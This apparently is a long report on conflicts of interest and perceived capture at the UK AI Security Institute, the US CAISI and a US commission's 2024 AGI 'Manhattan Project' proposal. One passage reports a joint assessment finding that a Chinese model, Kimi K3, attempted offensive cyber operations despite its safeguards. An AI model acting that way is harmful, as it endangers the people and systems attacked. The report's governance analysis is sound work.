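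The DSIT document *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists a stake in a Plural fund and direct investments in about 40 companies, including Helsing, which makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company. A relative of Clifford's worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and had been seconded to DSIT. Few of the American cases produced this much detail about an adviser's interests.

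The register sets out safeguards only for the post Clifford took in 2025, not for the summit or the 2024 review, when he was drafting the policy. He may have agreed some privately, but the public can't check them.

| | Hogarth, from 2023 | Clifford, as adviser from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies | Sold three in-scope holdings and gave up gains on a fourth | Could keep them, but not buy more or change their size without permission |
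| Faculty | Sold, at the June 2023 price | Sold, at no more than the price when he signed the agreement |
| Government procurement | Recused where he had an interest in the company | Recused from all of it |
| His investment firm | Stayed, but out of its decisions on in-scope companies | Stayed, but out of all its investment decisions until ten weeks after the post ended |

Clifford's terms were much broader than Hogarth's, covering data centres and digital skills as well as AI models, and they also required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Recusal works for a contract with one company but badly for a plan to expand a whole industry, because almost every recommendation could help some of his investments and he could hardly recuse himself from the whole plan. The suspicion in his case is of boosterism, which people who worry about doomers in Whitehall have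 discussed less.

DSIT also told Clifford that it did not expect his roles at ARIA and the institute to conflict with the adviser's job. The following year, on September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that he would run its relations with governments outside North America. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, Clifford planned to remain ARIA's chair even though ARIA was a paying customer of Anthropic, but he then quit because of the new job.

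Officials had known of Clifford's intention since July 31 and agreed safeguards with him in August. Two days after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister for AI whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned on September 6.

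The science minister's reply did not answer that question directly. McDonald (2026) said Clifford would stay until November 6 under tighter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's process. Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic said he had no part in their commercial dealings. But the department had approved the plan in private, and MPs made it look indefensible within a few days.

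### Testing by permission

Defenders of the institute usually argue that it needs both staff from the labs and the labs' cooperation to do its job. The argument about staff is fairly convincing. The taskforce said in 2023 that its early hires had increased the government's expertise in frontier AI tenfold, which suggests the government had very little before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that those who joined also took lower salaries than the private sector offered. This makes it less likely that researchers from the labs joined to enrich their former employers.

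The labs promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models in June 2023, but the institute still has no legal power to demand it. This gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

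The institute has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on keeping AI under human control. The backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Eric Schmidt's philanthropy. The fund does not pay for the institute's own tests, but Anthropic, whose models the institute examines, has helped to finance part of the institute's programme.

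There is little sign that the institute's friendly relations with AI companies have made its findings flattering to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Outsiders cannot tell what it might have found or published if it had a legal right to access the models.

The labs can easily withhold permission to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House dropped the request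 after 17 days.

Anthropic skipped the test a few days after hiring the organiser of Britain's safety summit, and in the same month its chief executive called for slower AI development. If personal ties had created a cosy arrangement between the company and British officials, Anthropic would probably have kept up the tests, if only for show. The episode fits corrosive capture better, since the labs ended up with a regulator-like body they could ignore. But nobody has shown that they lobbied Britain to keep it that way, and ministers had their own reasons to avoid a law that might drive AI companies elsewhere.

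### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that the institute had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

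He was largely right about the work, but the timing was political. The Trump administration, which was hostile to "AI safety", had just taken office, and Kyle was talking about unleashing AI to grow the economy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the UK institute's turn towards defence, including a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and warned that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses.

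The change made things worse for critics who had complained in 2023 that concern about extinction was drawing attention away from discrimination. The institute's agenda now explicitly excluded bias, but that October the government still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects. The concern that Clarke had associated with effective altruists therefore remained on the agenda, under a name that sounded much less like them.

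### Why the institute kept its funding

By late 2026 the AI Security Institute had grown from dozens of staff to hundreds and was still publishing. It reported, for instance, that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. Its American counterpart had meanwhile lost leaders and stopped some of its publications.

Civil service rules explain part of the difference. British civil servants normally keep their posts when the government changes. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, stayed on after Labour's victory in 2024 and was then promoted within DSIT. His interim replacement, Adam Beaumont, had worked in government since 2007 and came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Careers like these make it hard to portray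 the two men as people a donor placed in government.

But the rules did not protect Hogarth, who was a ministerial appointee with a fixed term. Labour could have let him go but gave him new terms in December 2024 and February 2025. The rules also do not stop ministers from cutting a budget or closing an office. The government abolished DSIT in 2026 but kept the institute. The better explanation is that both main parties wanted the institute. A Conservative prime minister founded it, Labour found that it gave Britain some standing with Washington and the labs, and its new name made it easier to defend to an American administration that disliked the old one.

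The current leaders have backgrounds in technology and government. Henry de Zoete, the director since August 2026, is a technology entrepreneur who advised the government for years and helped to set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has spent a decade in government departments, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). In November the institute's leaders gave Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, a much blunter warning than most governments have published.

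They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham asked them to publish the letter and quoted it to MPs on November 30, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier.

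A suspicious listener would point to those calls, and would add that the companies hold the best evidence of AI speeding up AI research. The institute cannot measure a lab's rate of progress unless the lab cooperates. But it can test safety techniques itself, so the sentence about those techniques deserves more trust than the one about acceleration. Burnham had other reasons for concern that week, including a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled.

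The letter suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI, so its publication is weak evidence of how independent the institute would be if its findings embarrassed him. The institute's staff work inside a government department, and civil service rules protect their jobs but don't give them the right to publish against a minister's wishes.

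## Appointments at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration set up the American counterpart to Britain's institute in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tests advanced AI models with their makers' consent. Two of its appointments met objections over outside ties. In 2024 some NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano because of his links to effective altruism, but he kept his job. In 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, lost his job within days. The White House reportedly forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic.

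### The objection to Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported an "internal crisis" at NIST. At least two anonymous sources said staff members and scientists were threatening to resign because they expected Christiano to get a senior post at the institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had supposedly made the choice herself, and one source said officials had rushed it through without telling anyone until that day. The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

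VentureBeat's article is reasonable evidence that somebody at NIST was unhappy, but its sourcing is too thin to establish that there was a crisis. VentureBeat wrote that its sources had direct knowledge of the situation, but not that they worked at NIST. It also didn't say how many people were threatening to leave, so the number could have been two or fifty. No staff member complained by name, though few people would want to criticise the secretary's choice publicly while working for her.

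Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, defended the choice. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that President Biden's executive order had given NIST. On X he wrote that a quick hire was worth celebrating because the order's deadlines were so tight. But he also sympathised with the scientists. He said NIST was known for methodical measurement and was now in "uncharted territory" because it had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment led NIST's best scientists to leave.

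Kaushik's point about measurement seems more serious than the complaint about effective altruism, because it would have applied to anyone who took the job. The complaint about haste also had a precedent, since the House Science Committee had criticised NIST three months earlier for a lack of openness about research grants.

Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his background. He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded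 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project to test frontier models independently of their makers, which became METR.

"Extremely qualified" was a slight overstatement, because this is not a weapons expert's record. But very few people had more experience testing what frontier models can do, and NIST could get advice on weapons from elsewhere in government.

His critics could also point to his forecasts, which were startling for an official at a measurement agency. In an April 2023 blog post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He thought there was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that the numbers were imprecise and that he gave different ones on different days.

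A tester who believes this may look harder for danger than a colleague who doesn't. That is a good reason to have other people check the tests, but a weaker reason to keep him out of the job, because the job was to look for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and other testers can look for the same abilities and compare results. He was also one of seven leaders. Another was Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who studies philanthropy and was assigned to bring in the views of civil society groups.

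### Resignations and recusals

Nobody seems to have resigned publicly over the appointment. Christiano has outlasted the people who chose him. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, 18 months into a Republican administration, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That funding is relevant to Transformer's praise of the institute's staff but hardly affects its report of who works there.

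It is less clear what Christiano recused himself from. His ties to the labs attracted less attention in 2024 than his beliefs, although the ties were easier to document. He had worked at OpenAI and had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside RAND's Jason Matheny. He left the trust in April 2024 to join the government.

His trusteeship was recent enough for the federal rules on apparent conflicts to apply. Those rules would normally have kept him out of specific matters involving Anthropic for a year, unless the agency authorised him to take part. An agreement to test Anthropic's models would probably count as such a matter.

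Commerce mentioned no recusals when it announced the appointment, and it seems not to have published anything like the register that the British government kept for Ian Hogarth. The public therefore can't tell whether Christiano stayed away from Anthropic's models for a year or had permission to test them. This would have been a better target for his critics than effective altruism, because recusal can address a former trusteeship but not an official's forecasts.

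### The change of name in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, when the new Trump administration was preparing to dismiss federal employees who were still on probation, a period that usually lasts a year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts might destroy it. The same cuts threatened the NIST staff who ran a subsidy programme for chip factories. Because the cuts endangered any new office, they are not evidence that the administration was targeting effective altruists at this one.

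In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he did not accuse the staff of serving a donor or a company.

The change brought the body closer to companies. NIST (2025), a presentation from that month, describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Anyone who worries about corrosive capture would find that role more troubling than what Christiano reads. But a body that cannot compel tests has to maintain good relations with the labs whatever it is called, as the British institute does.

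### Collin Burns's four days

Burns had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic before Commerce picked him to lead CAISI in April 2026. His Anthropic background was awkward at the time because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, keeping its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that this label is usually for foreign adversaries.

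On April 23, the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, published the Commerce Department's account of what happened to Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still onboarding. The Washington Post published a harsher account the next day, which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, later summarised.

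| | Commerce's account, in Mitchell | The Washington Post's account, in MeriTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's position | Chosen as director, still in onboarding | Director |
| What happened | Commerce selected Chris Fall instead | Officials asked Burns to resign |
| Reason | The department wanted to "move in a different direction" | The White House realised he had worked for Anthropic |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Transformer puts Burns's time in the post at four days, and someone in his first week may well be both the director and still in onboarding. Mitchell's article also carries a correction, because an earlier version said that Burns would leave CAISI. The corrected wording suits Commerce, which can then describe the decision as a change of plans rather than a firing. But it would be odd for the department to start onboarding one director while freely choosing another,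 and much less odd if someone more senior had overruled the first choice.

Later reports support the view that Burns lost a job he had already started. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a director whom the government hired and then fired within days. The reason is less certain. Commerce gave none in its statement to the Daily Signal. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, while Transformer attributes the removal only "in part" to hostility towards the company.

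The Post's explanation is probably right. It fits the timing, and nobody has reported a complaint about Burns's competence or conduct. If it is right, Commerce and the White House were not communicating properly, because Burns's work at Anthropic was publicly known and the people who recruited him must have known about it.

### Was removing Burns a reasonable precaution?

CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and the government was in an open dispute with the company. If a director who had just left Anthropic reported that its latest model was safe, many people would doubt the report, even if it was right. A government can reasonably want a testing body to be led by someone whose reports would not raise that doubt.

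The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is much milder than ending an appointment. Burns could have sold any shares he held and let a deputy handle Anthropic's tests for a year. This would have been inconvenient, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models CAISI most needs to test, but it would have preserved the appointment. None of the published accounts mentions an offer of recusal or any concern about his finances. It is also unclear which way Burns's experience would have biased him, since people who leave a lab are sometimes its harshest critics.

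The administration's treatment of other people and products also makes the conflict-of-interest explanation look doubtful. Burns had worked for OpenAI too, and nobody reported an objection to that. An administration worried about Anthropic's influence on testing would presumably have looked at Christiano, who designs the tests and had been one of Anthropic's trustees, but he stayed. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that the company had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. The administration seems to have objected to Burns because he would be the public face of the office and his last employer was out of favour.

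### Beliefs and former employers

Critics objected to Christiano's beliefs and his membership in the effective altruism movement. Neither a financial disclosure form nor the sale of his assets could have reassured a critic who thinks that effective altruists exaggerate the danger from AI. Only his work could have helped, if other people were able to examine it.

The complaint about Burns ended his appointment, while the complaint about Christiano had no visible effect. One would expect the complaint about Burns to have been easier to resolve, because it concerned an employer. Ties to an employer are much easier to check, and governments have dealt with them for decades through divestment, waiting periods and recusal.

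The outcomes probably differed because of who objected. Christiano was reportedly opposed by career staff, who could not stop an appointment the secretary wanted and could only threaten to leave, while Burns was opposed by people in the White House. The strength of the evidence had little to do with either outcome. Nobody showed that Christiano had distorted a test because of his beliefs, and Burns did not stay long enough to do so.

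Neither case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Both are cases of perceived capture, Christiano's by a movement and Burns's by a company. But the government may have refused Burns to punish his former employer rather than because it feared bias, and the two motives can't be separated with confidence from the reports.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall was a safer choice politically because nobody could tie him to Anthropic. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had since spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a technical research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk.

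Fall resigned on July 20, 2026. Rozen reported for Reuters that Commerce gave no reason. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. That may be true, but in April the department praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring as the next director and did not describe him as temporary in its statements to reporters.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Khanna (2026) attributes this claim to press reports. But the press reported Fall's departure as a resignation, and Khanna also calls it one on the first page of his letter. Without better evidence, Fall does not belong on a list of officials who lost their jobs because of suspicion.

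Fall may simply have left out of frustration. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reported that Fall's office seemed to have tested the technology only days earlier, and that its findings had little influence on the decision. Those with more influence included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. A scientist in charge of testing might well resent that, but nobody has shown that it is why Fall left.

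Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks before Fall resigned, and he now runs both organizations. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press found the post still vacant on November 8, and there was no sign of an appointment by early December.

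### The halt in published evaluations

A tester suspected of bias can best protect itself by publishing its work. If Christiano's beliefs or a director's previous job had skewed CAISI's results, outside researchers could have repeated the tests and shown it. In June 2026 the White House largely stopped CAISI from publishing.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Unnamed sources said that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. They were concerned that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

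The stated motive is at least consistent with the rest of the policy. The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. None of the reports linked the pause to Anthropic's influence or to effective altruism.

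Two legislators from different parties wanted CAISI to publish its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that the centre's public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, was concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in AI models, which Trump's 2025 AI plan had told it to publish as appropriate.

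The halt was not complete, because in July NIST's website published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which CAISI had written with the British institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Publishing this does not fit well with the official reason for the halt, since attackers can learn from such a report which model to use. It would be easier to explain if officials mainly wanted to keep quiet about American models, though one report is weak evidence. The British institute's involvement may also have made the report harder to suppress.

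In May, Commerce had already removed a section of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why, according to Transformer. The removal has no known connection to Burns or anyone else's loyalties.

OpenAI had asked for CAISI to be strengthened a week before the *Journal*'s report. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI wanted the centre silenced, although the pause could look like a favour to the industry because a company might like its test results to stay secret.

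### Whom the institute answers to

The body took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the end of September 2026, after the administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI. The new name is not evidence of suspicion of the staff, but changes to the reporting line came soon afterwards.

On October 12 the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's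 removal. No source connects the invitation to the removal, though the timing is suggestive.

In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. An informal reporting line is in some ways worse than a formal one, because outsiders have no document showing who can change or withhold a finding.

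Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be partly right, given how little influence CAISI had from within Commerce. Nobody has yet identified a finding that the White House changed, but most of the findings are unpublished, so outsiders would find it hard to notice.

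The centre is short of money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The centre also has no permanent head, two years after Christiano's critics worried that a well-funded movement would take it over.

Some members of Congress want to write the centre into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would do so and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. A statute would make it harder for an administration to close the centre or quietly transfer its work to another agency. It would have protected Burns from removal only if it also limited the reasons for which the White House could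 remove a director, and it would bring back the public reports only if it required the centre to publish them.

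## The 2024 proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, a US government commission urged Congress to fund a race to develop AGI before China. Critics suspected the commission of serving the defence contractors and AI companies that stood to benefit. Paul Christiano and the RAND researchers, by contrast, had attracted suspicion for treating advanced AI as a danger.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. Party leaders in Congress appoint its 12 members. The commission can recommend laws but has no power to spend money or make policy.

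### What the commission asked for

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report, and it appears in the chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

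The commission wanted Congress to grant two powers:

- The executive branch could sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would get the money to pay for them.
- The secretary of defense would give a "DX" rating to items that AI depends on. This is the highest priority the government can attach to an order, and suppliers must fill DX orders before others. If chips ran short, the project would get them first.

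The commission didn't propose a budget or say who should run the programme. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, as the bomb and the moon landing had been with industry. He said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

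The commission also left unclear what the programme was supposed to build. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence. A contractor might meet the first standard years before the second, and Congress would not know whether to stop funding the work.

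When Axios asked about the fear that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way", but his answer didn't address whether either government could control it.

### The evidence that China was racing

When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In its own chapter, which is much less alarming, the commission found that the United States led in most of what AI needs.

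| Ingredient | What the commission reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese makers about five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Three US companies with 67% of the world market, three Chinese ones with about 8% |
| AI models | Chinese companies one to two years behind by industry estimates, though near GPT-4 on some measures |
| Data | Advantages on both sides |
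| Elite researchers | 57% working in the United States and 12% in China in 2022, against 65% and under 3% in 2019 |

The USCC chapter does show that China's government badly wants to lead in AI. It cites a 2017 state plan to lead by 2030, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment since 2014, and a target of raising the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But these policies would also make sense for a country that wanted better factories, surveillance and weapons and had no interest in AGI.

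Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The 2017 plan set a target of about $190 billion for China's AI industry in 2030, not far above one market forecast of $155 billion, which suggested ordinary industrial ambition. Lovely argued that the commission should have produced its evidence that China was racing, if it had any, but did not claim that China was definitely not racing. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

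Lovely compared the proposal to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians justified a large military build-up by warning that the Soviet Union had more missiles. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

The report also contained basic errors about AI. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. Correcting these errors would not have made the case for a race stronger or weaker. If anything, they are slight evidence against the idea that an AI company drafted the text, since its staff would have known the products' names.

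Kuiken defended the proposal by arguing that America should not wait for proof. He told Axios that he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. He said at a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024) that a country that came second would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". Two months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans. By May 2025 Kuiken was assuming that China's "best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

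DeepSeek's success supports part of this argument, because it showed that Chinese labs were closer than many people had thought. But DeepSeek is a private lab, and its success does not show that China has a state programme to build AGI. Kuiken's rule is also awkward, because if the United States should always assume that China is further ahead than it looks, evidence that China is behind can never count against racing.

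Obsolete later added a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu saw no Chinese Manhattan Project and thought the country expected to let Americans go first and then catch up cheaply. This is one visitor's account, from before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Gwern's own objection does not depend on it. If the United States reached AGI a year early, Gwern argued, other countries would learn that it was possible and start racing too. Gwern asked what America would do with that year, which the commission's recommendation does not address.

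### Jacob Helberg and Palantir

Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican speaker of the House, appointed Helberg to the commission. Throughout his time there, from 2023 to 2024, Helberg was also a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the US military.

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, lists his other ties. His 2025 financial disclosure showed between $100,001 and $250,000 of Palantir stock. He co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which Palantir sponsors and where legislators meet executives from AI and defence companies. His husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director of the investment firm Khosla Ventures and a former partner at Founders Fund. Both firms have invested in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, officiated at the couple's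 wedding.

Critics had objected to Helberg's two jobs before the AGI proposal. In March 2024, when he was lobbying Congress to force the sale of TikTok, The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024) quoted Bill Hartung, a scholar of the defence industry, calling Helberg's position "a clear conflict-of-interest". The experts The Intercept consulted did not think the law barred him from serving. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that had also criticised Horizon's fellowships, wanted Helberg to make clear whether he was speaking as Karp's adviser or as an adviser to Congress.

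Helberg's job at Palantir was public. His official USCC biography began with it, and Reuters mentioned it when quoting him on AGI. But The Intercept found that nobody brought up Palantir at a commission hearing in February 2024, apparently the hearing on emerging technologies that the commission later used for its AGI chapter. Neither the commission nor Palantir responded to the article.

The AGI proposal seems to have been Kuiken's, although Helberg was the commissioner critics noticed. Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table". He is a Democratic appointee who had been Chuck Schumer's national security adviser and had helped set up the Senate's AI Insight Forums, where Politico spotted two Horizon fellows. According to his USCC biography, *Mike Kuiken*, he now sits on an Anthropic advisory council on national security. The biography doesn't give the date he joined, so the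 role is not evidence that he had a tie to any AI company when he made the proposal.

Critics have linked the Center for a New American Security both to people who sell AI and to people who fear it, depending on which donor they mention. Helberg was a fellow there, and the Revolving Door Project counts this against him because the think tank has taken at least $225,000 from Palantir since 2019. Critics of RAND had included the same think tank in Open Philanthropy's network because it took that foundation's money too.

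### Who would have been paid

The kinds of company that the commission listed would have benefited directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all have expected contracts, and Nvidia would have sold them more chips. Palantir would probably have benefited less directly, because it is better known for military uses of AI than for training the largest models.

Palantir had more to gain from a different plan, a draft executive order for a series of projects in military technology, which The Washington Post described in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (July 2024). The newspaper named Anduril, Palantir and Scale as companies likely to benefit from more military spending on AI. Because of the shared name, critics can easily confuse this plan for military technology in general with the commission's plan for AGI.

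Some of these companies had publicly argued for the proposal's premise. Karp told investors that Palantir's software would matter more as the Chinese threat became more real. A week before the commission reported, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told a Washington think tank that America faced a "compute gap". Helberg had also organised a conference in May 2024 that was to bring Karp and more than 100 other technology chiefs and investors to Washington. NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024) describes the aim as "drumming up more hawkishness" about Chinese AI.

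None of this amounts to asking for a government AGI programme, and neither Lovely nor the Revolving Door Project identified a company that had asked for one. The labs might even have had mixed feelings about one, because government money tends to bring government control, and a lab left out of the programme would have had to wait for chips behind its rivals' DX orders.

The claim that AGI will decide the balance of power flatters the companies building it, much as critics say extinction warnings do. Unlike those warnings, it also gives the government a reason to buy from the companies. But by Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' likely gain is not enough to show capture.

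### The proposal after 2024

Congress does not appear to have set up the AGI programme the commission wanted. In February 2025 Congress was mostly occupied with the budget, Axios reported, while the commissioners were still circulating their report. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, later called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI, according to Foreign Policy.

The executive branch used the Manhattan Project comparison more than it followed the proposal's plan. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. AGI was not the programme's stated goal. The following month Helberg, by then a senior State Department official, launched Pax Silica, an agreement with other governments to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI.

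The Revolving Door Project also reports that Helberg and his associates drafted an order in 2024 to undo President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Trump then gave him "exactly what he wanted". This is weak evidence of influence, because Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, and Trump would probably have revoked it without Helberg's help.

The suspicion did no visible damage to either commissioner's career. Schumer reappointed Kuiken, who is vice chair for the commission's 2026 report, to a term that runs through 2027. Trump nominated Helberg as under secretary of state for economic affairs. *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* (Shaw, 2025) reports that his Senate hearing in June 2025 included no substantial discussion of his conflicts of interest. The Senate confirmed him that October.

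### How the government handled Helberg's investments

Helberg disclosed 1,614 assets and sources of income, worth at least $112 million, which was more than most nominees had to declare. His ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, *Ethics Undertakings*, 2025) required him to leave Palantir, sell his shares in it within 90 days of confirmation, and stay out of specific matters involving the company for a year. He and Rabois also had to sell hundreds of other holdings, including Alphabet and Amazon. In the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, he stated that he had done all this and had received no waivers.

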